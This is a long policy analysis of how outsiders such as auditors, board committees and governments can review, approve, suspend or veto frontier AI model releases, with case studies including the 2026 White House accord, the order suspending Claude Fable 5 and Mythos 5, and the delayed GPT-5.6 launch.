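On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

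The four-point accord calls on the companies to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and to give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors or evaluators are to assess whether these controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress. Trump himself described the accord as "morally binding." According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no means of enforcement.

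The accord originally had no dates. The White House published five deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance with the accord.

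The deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, and Stan points out that nothing fixes when they must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive a report in 2028 and still have met the commitment. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the companies must have the standards that an auditor would normally check them against. Auditors who arrive early might help to improve those standards, but they would then be assessing their own advice.

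The accord provides for a response to the auditor inside the company, but the published deadlines do not require anyone to answer in public. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that internal teams are to address the risks that assessments identify, and that the board committee oversees both the findings and the company's responses. If the committee takes this role seriously, managers will have to explain themselves to people who may be able to overrule them. But the directors owe their duties to the company, and the public may never learn what the auditor found or how the managers replied.

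The accord therefore falls short of comply or explain. It is closer to consultation with a route to the board, one of the escalation options Charnock and colleagues describe. It also has no provision on releases. If an auditor found the day before a launch that a company's monitoring was inadequate, neither the September commitments nor the December dates would oblige the company to postpone the launch or explain why it went ahead.

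The accord can be read more generously, as a first step. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the meeting. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Ignoring the accord could also do a company considerable political harm. OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it had no legal duty to, and a company whose auditor reported a serious failure might expect a similar request. But that pressure would come from the administration's other powers and its willingness to use them, since an auditor whose findings stay confidential could not create it.

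The signatories could close most of the gap without new legislation. Each could instruct its auditor to publish its main recommendations, with narrow redactions, and promise to respond publicly to each one within 30 days. If a finding bears on a planned release, the developer would have to respond before the launch. Anthropic may be best placed to do this, since it already lets METR publish conclusions and mentioned the accord when it announced METR's embedded team in October. Arranging for publication is the harder part, and a duty to reply would be easy to add.

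### Who checks the auditors

Even a well-designed duty to respond achieves little if the auditor does not want to criticise the developer. Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. It might also be judging controls it helped to design, which the accord's timetable makes more likely.

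Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if companies must hire accredited assessors. That is a reason to be wary of the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules could exclude small research groups that understand models well but lack an established audit firm's credentials. Desai does concede that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The objection also doesn't depend on who makes it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, written from the evaluators' side eleven days before the accord, asked for many of the same protections, including full editorial control and disclosure of conflicts. It also called for companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements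 with one another, which would make a single compliant auditor less useful to a company.

Financial auditing offers a partial answer to the problem of selection. Managers have an interest in choosing a lenient auditor, so since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 US law has made the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing its auditor. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms. The AI companies could adopt a similar selection rule immediately by letting the independent board committee that the accord already requires choose the auditor and decide whether to renew its contract. They cannot provide independent inspection themselves, because an inspector that the audited companies had set up and paid for would need checking too.

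## Conditional sign-off: release waits until set conditions are met

Under conditional sign-off, a company must wait for approval before it launches, and the approver must grant it once the company meets the written conditions. This is stricter than comply or explain, which lets a company that skipped a safety test launch anyway if it publishes an explanation.

A developer would usually prefer conditional sign-off to a veto. It knows before it starts what it has to build, and if it meets the conditions and the approver still refuses, it can show that the approver broke the agreement. The drawback is that the conditions may miss a danger. Suppose the biosecurity institute in the invented case finds that the model gives no help with the pathogens named in its conditions but explains how to alter a different one. The institute would still have to approve the release and could only issue a warning.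 A cautious drafter might add the condition "and the model raises no other serious concern", but the institute would decide what counts as serious, which would turn the sign-off into a veto.

### Conditions, evidence and changes to the model

A developer that writes the conditions can also change them. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about, which may be true. But an outside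 approver bound by the company's definition might have had to pass a model that would have failed three months earlier. An approver that writes its own conditions is instead tempted to add one whenever it wants to refuse. Locking the conditions before training starts would restrain both the developer and the approver.

The conditions can require a particular test or a convincing argument. Anthropic began with tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the threshold. Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Its current recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument", and it concedes that developers may differ widely on what a good risk assessment is. Anthropic had good reasons to want flexibility, but an approver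 that must judge whether an argument is "strong" has almost as much discretion as one with a veto.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the institute must approve the model if fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. Testers make 300 attempts, and none succeeds. A safeguard that fails once in 200 attempts, five times the permitted rate, would still produce this result about 22% of the time. If the institute has to prove that the safeguard falls short, it has no evidence and must approve the model. If the company has to prove with 95% confidence that the safeguard is good enough, it needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes, so the release waits.

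The stricter rule also blocks good models. A safeguard that fails once in 2,000 attempts is twice as good as the condition requires, but it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without failing. A longer test that allows a few successful attacks would be fairer. All these figures depend on the attempts being independent, but real attackers learn from their failures.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter even when the reviewer is not especially alarmed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. If the developer had the burden of proof, that finding alone would justify withholding approval.

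Approval also needs an expiry rule, because developers keep changing their models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. A sign-off could lapse at the same measurable points. It should also lapse if the company weakens the safeguards, since that makes even an unchanged model more dangerous. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. An approval that depended only on the model's version number would have remained valid after that change.

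### When the approver does not answer

Suppose the institute in the invented case has 30 days to decide whether the company has met the conditions. The company can make the institute more likely to miss that deadline by sending thousands of pages of raw logs just before a holiday. The earlier comparison of default rules left this out by assuming that the institute would miss one deadline in five, whatever the company did.

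Suppose first that a missed deadline counts as approval and that the developer loses 5 from the delay each time an application is refused. As shown earlier, that loss is enough to make it submit the safeguarded model if the institute misses only one deadline in five. But if the developer can raise the chance of a missed deadline to one in two, leaving out the safeguard is worth 12.5 to it, compared with 10 for including it. It then leaves the safeguard out, and society's average gain drops from 130 to 15.

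If the institute's silence counts as refusal, the developer earns its 10 only when the institute answers. The developer therefore has a reason to send a short, clear file and make its staff available for questions. Even if the institute still misses half its deadlines, society averages 65, so counting silence as refusal works better when the developer can overwhelm the institute.

If silence counts as refusal, though, the institute could block a release by doing nothing and never say which condition the company had failed, which again amounts to a veto. A drafter could require written reasons by day 30 and let the company appeal if none arrive. Silence could also trigger the fallback suggested earlier, release to a few vetted laboratories.

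### The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint approval body well before most developers had safety frameworks. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through review before its first release or downstream deployment.

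Each company was an outsider to the other, since neither could dismiss the other's representatives. But Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was building products on its models, so both stood to gain from a launch. The arrangement was therefore better suited to catching carelessness by one company than to stopping a risk that both wanted to take.

It did not reliably catch carelessness either. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, says Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 and confirmed it only after the investigation came out. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

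The board could withhold its approval, but it could not stop Microsoft from running the model on its own servers. A sign-off clause needs some means of enforcement, such as a contractual penalty or a technical lock that only the approver can open.

OpenAI's own directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, Sam Altman told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The summary adds that Altman failed to tell the directors about the Indian test. Madhyamam reports that another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting, and that Microsoft had not disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it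 is unclear what Altman knew and when. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they would not have had to rely on Altman's account.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. But the directors could impose that penalty because they had power over the chief executive, and it fell on Altman rather than on Microsoft, which had run the test.

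A later dispute concerns whether a new version needs a new review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one. Although this is an opposing lawyer's allegation, it illustrates why the approver, rather than the developer, should decide whether an earlier approval covers a new model.

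### Anthropic's rule on marginal risk

A marginal-risk argument is the claim that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If such an argument "plays a major role" in Anthropic's decision to move forward, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough.

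Every developer can make this argument about every other. If they all do, the total danger can grow while each considers its own contribution small.

However, management has considerable control over whether the rule applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and a company with several reasons for going ahead can describe marginal risk as a minor reason. According to GovAI, the February version set a lower bar, requiring the board and trust to approve any decision based "partly" on marginal risk. GovAI also says Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The current rule creates a similar incentive to find that the absolute risk is low, since the company then does not need the marginal-risk argument.

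The trustees' approval is closer to a veto than to a conditional sign-off, because the requirements apply to the report's contents and the trustees could still refuse if the report met them all. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument, its report must compare its models with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also cover the benefits of going ahead and the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

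The trustees' power to refuse is also limited because they approve a periodic report, not a release, and the models it covers may already be on sale. The policy does not specify what happens to those models if the trustees reject the report, and the approval rule does not clearly cover the separate analyses of models released between reports.

The two approvers differ in their independence from management. The board includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The trust elects a majority of the directors, four of seven according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The same article reports that the trust can block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a much weaker power, a right to advance notice of certain key board actions.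 It is unclear whether either power covers model releases.

The trust's independence is also limited. Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees can refuse the chief executive, but perhaps not the founders if employees back them.

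Anthropic does not appear to have announced any approval under this rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes approvingly that the August risk report considered both absolute and marginal risk, but this does not mean that marginal risk played a major role. GovAI suggests requiring the board's sign-off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. Outsiders could check that trigger more easily than the company's reasons, and requiring the trust's approval as well would make the sign-off more independent.

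### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The panel's decision would affect OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, but it would not release or stop a model.

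The panel resembled conditional sign-off because it was to judge whether a factual condition held, not whether AGI was desirable. But the companies did not publish what test the panel would apply, who would choose its members or how long it would have to decide. Even experts independent of both companies might have had to use a definition of AGI that the companies had negotiated to divide money between themselves.

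The panel now seems to have little left to decide. In April 2026, the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, and they did not mention the panel when they announced the new terms. Neither company appears to have named any members. A sign-off that exists only in a contract between two parties lasts only as long as both want it, even if its subject matters to other people.

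### China's registration of public services

In China, government regulators set the conditions for release. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company registers the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, usually through a provincial office, before opening it to the public. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

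A technical standard from February 2024 set unusually specific conditions. A company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard followed in November 2025.

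Formally, this is a filing system, not a licensing system. The rules for filing algorithms give officials 30 working days once the documents are complete, but silence does not count as approval. Officials can also ask for more documents or run their own tests, so a company that meets every published numerical requirement may still have to wait. In practice, the system falls somewhere between conditional sign-off and a veto.

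China's conditions mainly concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, so a model could meet them and still give dangerous help with a pathogen. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company's staff could use a powerful model for months without registering it. The Chinese state has much more power over developers than Anthropic's trust does, but it uses that power at a late stage and mostly on other risks.

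### Toner's case for regular assessments

Toner, who now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks release should not be the main checkpoint. She argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch quickly that any test or government approval required beforehand will come under pressure and could easily be rushed. Staff could also misuse an unreleased model, or an adversary could obtain it. She would instead assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, "say, quarterly".

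OpenAI's history supports the first part of her argument. In spring 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet GPT-4o's May launch date, the Sun Journal reported. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers later had only days for some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Both accounts rely on people inside or close to the company, and both concern its own testing. An outside approver that management cannot dismiss should find it easier to resist such pressure, but a rushed review will still end in approval if the approver's silence counts as consent.

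Anthropic's experience supports the second part. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the model in a scheduled risk report, whereas a check tied to a launch might have missed it.

But quarterly assessments can be rushed too. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. This is a stronger argument against doing everything each quarter than against a regular schedule. Finishing an assessment three days late does a company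 very little harm, whereas postponing an announced launch may do it a great deal. An agency could test a few dangerous abilities each quarter and carry out a full assessment once or twice a year.

The harder problem is a model that appears between assessments. If assessments take place every 13 weeks, regardless of the launch date, the chance that one falls in the invented case's six weeks before release is only about 46%. The company could also time its launch to avoid an assessment.

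A later assessment may still help if customers reach a model only through the company's servers, because the company can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot control the copies after release. A company also cannot take back dangerous information that any model has already given to users. If the model in the invented case gives someone a working plan for a pathogen in its first week, that person will still have the plan after the model is withdrawn.

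A release check therefore remains necessary for these dangers, but some of the testing can happen earlier. The quarterly assessment could limit the abilities a model may have if the developer releases it with given safeguards. Before a launch, the approver would only have to confirm that the model is below the limit and that the safeguards work. A model above the limit would have to wait for a full assessment, which would give the developer a reason to show the approver its strongest models early.

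## Binding veto: an outsider can stop or reverse a release

Of the five forms of authority, only a binding veto lets an outsider stop a release when the developer has met every written condition, disagrees about the danger and wants to go ahead. It also lets a mistaken or hostile approver block the release of a harmless model.

### What makes a veto binding

An outsider can stop or reverse a release only if it has legal force or controls something the developer cannot do without. A government agency may have legal force. A cloud company has control if its servers run the model, and the biosecurity institute in the invented case would have it if it held one of two digital keys needed to load the model onto public servers. Such control works without a court, but only until the developer finds another cloud company or changes the system so that the institute's key is no longer needed.

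For a veto to be binding, nobody at the developer can have the right to override the refusal. If the company's board can set a refusal aside by a two-thirds vote, the institute's refusal is only advice, though it is awkward to reject. A court's right to overturn the refusal doesn't weaken the veto in the same way, because the developer does not control the court.

Defying the veto must also leave the developer worse off than obeying it. If the institute refuses the model outright, the developer earns 20 by releasing it without the safeguard anyway and nothing by obeying, so the expected penalty has to exceed 20. If regulators would catch only half of these violations, the fine has to exceed 40. Under conditional sign-off, an expected penalty of just over 10 was enough, because a developer that obeyed could still earn 10 by releasing the model with the safeguard.

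### What each kind of veto leaves to the developer

| Kind of veto | What the outsider can stop | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before release | Customers' first access to a model | Whether to train the model, how its own staff use it and how to protect it from theft |
| Suspension | Use of a released model for a limited time | How to fix the fault, or whether to drop the model |
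| Recall | Use of a released model for good | Whether staff keep using the model, and what to sell instead |
| Ban on training | The creation of a model | What to do with the models it already has |

If an outsider blocks a release, the developer can still use the model internally, including to build its successor. A ban on training prevents this, but the outsider then has to judge a model before it exists, with less evidence than at any later stage.

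Suspension suits dangers discovered after launch, but a suspension with no end date can become a recall that nobody has had to justify. The EU AI Act also provides for recall, which works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. An outsider can use any of these powers partially, for example by allowing only a few approved customers to have the model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

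Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and released Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

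Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, stressing that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

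On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Herrera and Nolan place the 90-minute deadline before the formal order, while *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

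Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick had not literally ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist, he replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out.

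The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Meanwhile, US officials and company executives told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

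The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a national-security threat. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials may have taken Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor as a refusal.

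#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that the letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

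Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered nearly every foreigner. A second authority allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under either, Commerce must still show that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users receive answers to their prompts but not the model's weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

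The government could argue that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon is itself controlled technology, though that theory fits a ban on certain answers better than a ban on the whole model. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

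#### The evidence

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It identified the report it believed had prompted the order and tested whether other models could reproduce its findings. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

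Officials considered the jailbreak much more serious. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that Commerce had considered inadequate.

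Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to another. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that after officials approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If Chinese access was the main concern, Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak do not address it. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, the public still cannot tell which danger the order was meant to prevent.

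#### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended within days without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them from both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

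By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". He wrote publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

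### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day, the White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

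OpenAI had itself determined that GPT‑5.6 Sol did not meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as it reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

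The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI objected publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It accepted the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general launch followed on 9 July.

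A White House official denied to Axios that the government had cleared anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. This accurately described the June executive order, which created only voluntary testing, but it was less convincing a week after Lutnick had announced that his department had helped to "approve" Fable 5. In July, Kessler told the House committee more directly that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the order's voluntary route.

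The GPT-5.6 delay therefore came at the request of a government that held a veto and had just used it on a competitor. The seven questions distinguish that request from the use of the veto.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision did the outsider affect? | Whether foreigners could use two released models | How widely to release a new model |
| Did the developer have to involve the outsider first? | No, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards | No, but OpenAI had shown officials the model |
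| What could the outsider see? | Fable's safeguards before launch, and later Amazon's findings | The model, OpenAI's plans and the names of its first customers |
| What followed from an objection? | Anthropic had to obey | OpenAI had no legal duty to obey but did so |
| What did silence mean? | Permission before 12 June, refusal afterwards | Permission on paper, though OpenAI waited for an answer |
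| What would going ahead have cost? | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty, but a risk of export controls |
| Who could change or enforce the terms? | Commerce, at any time, unless a court stopped it | The White House, which published no terms |

When a veto can be used matters as much as its legal force. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but the dispute began with a technique that Amazon reported afterwards. A power only to refuse releases would no longer have applied by then, so an outsider with a veto also needs some power to suspend a model after its release.

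### The case for a veto

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government but took its models down anyway. None of the weaker forms of authority would have had that result. Under comply or explain, Anthropic could have kept selling, because the statement it published was specific and reasoned enough to count as an explanation. Under conditional sign-off, Fable would have met a condition such as "no known universal jailbreak". In either case, if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials believed, attackers could have used the model while the dispute lasted.

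The veto was also fast, with only a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and the shutdown. Speed matters most when an outsider learns of a danger late and cannot reverse it, as with a working plan for a pathogen.

Both companies also made changes. Anthropic built its new filter and promised the government early access to its most advanced models, computing power for testing and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". The two episodes show that a veto can change what a company does even when the company disagrees, though neither proves that a veto prevented any harm. Rozenshtein notes that only days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had called for the government to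 have the power to block dangerous models.

### The case against

A mistaken refusal takes a useful product from everyone, and the Fable order may well have been a mistake. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, attackers could switch to one of them and lost very little when Fable was removed. Every developer has a reason to make this marginal-risk argument, but Anthropic's version is unusually strong because the company compared models on the exact task in dispute. Defenders also lost Mythos, and Toner told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aims because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process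 for assessing AI risk.

The standard could also be impossible to meet. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts know of no way to build them. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

It is harder to assess whether the government used its power politically. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. In August a federal judge struck down the label, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The ruling did not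 concern the export controls, and Sacks denied any connection between them and the Pentagon's action.

Officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which suggests they were not only punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and kept a partial launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution. OpenAI's earlier cooperation may explain the difference, as may its better relations with the White House. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant its safeguards or its loyalty. When an official can stop a product without stating a standard, outsiders cannot rule out that the decision depended on loyalty, even if the official acted in good faith.

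Delay is the most predictable drawback. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that restricting access put America's lead in AI at risk. Thirteen days is short compared with the years some products spend in review, but a developer that releases a model every month or two would lose a good part of each model's sales period.

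A veto may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The next partner that finds a jailbreak may not report it if doing so could shut down a product it sells or has invested in.

### Safeguards on the use of a veto

Most of these objections concern how an outsider uses a veto, so better terms can answer them in part. On 18 June four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the fault, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A good procedure would have supplied the answers along with the order. For the invented case, such a procedure might read:

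"The institute may suspend a model for up to 14 days if it finds that the model gives substantially more help with biological weapons than other available tools do. It shall give the company its evidence and written reasons within 48 hours. Only an independent appeal panel may extend the suspension. The company may appeal at any time, and the panel shall rule within ten days. The suspension stands during an appeal."

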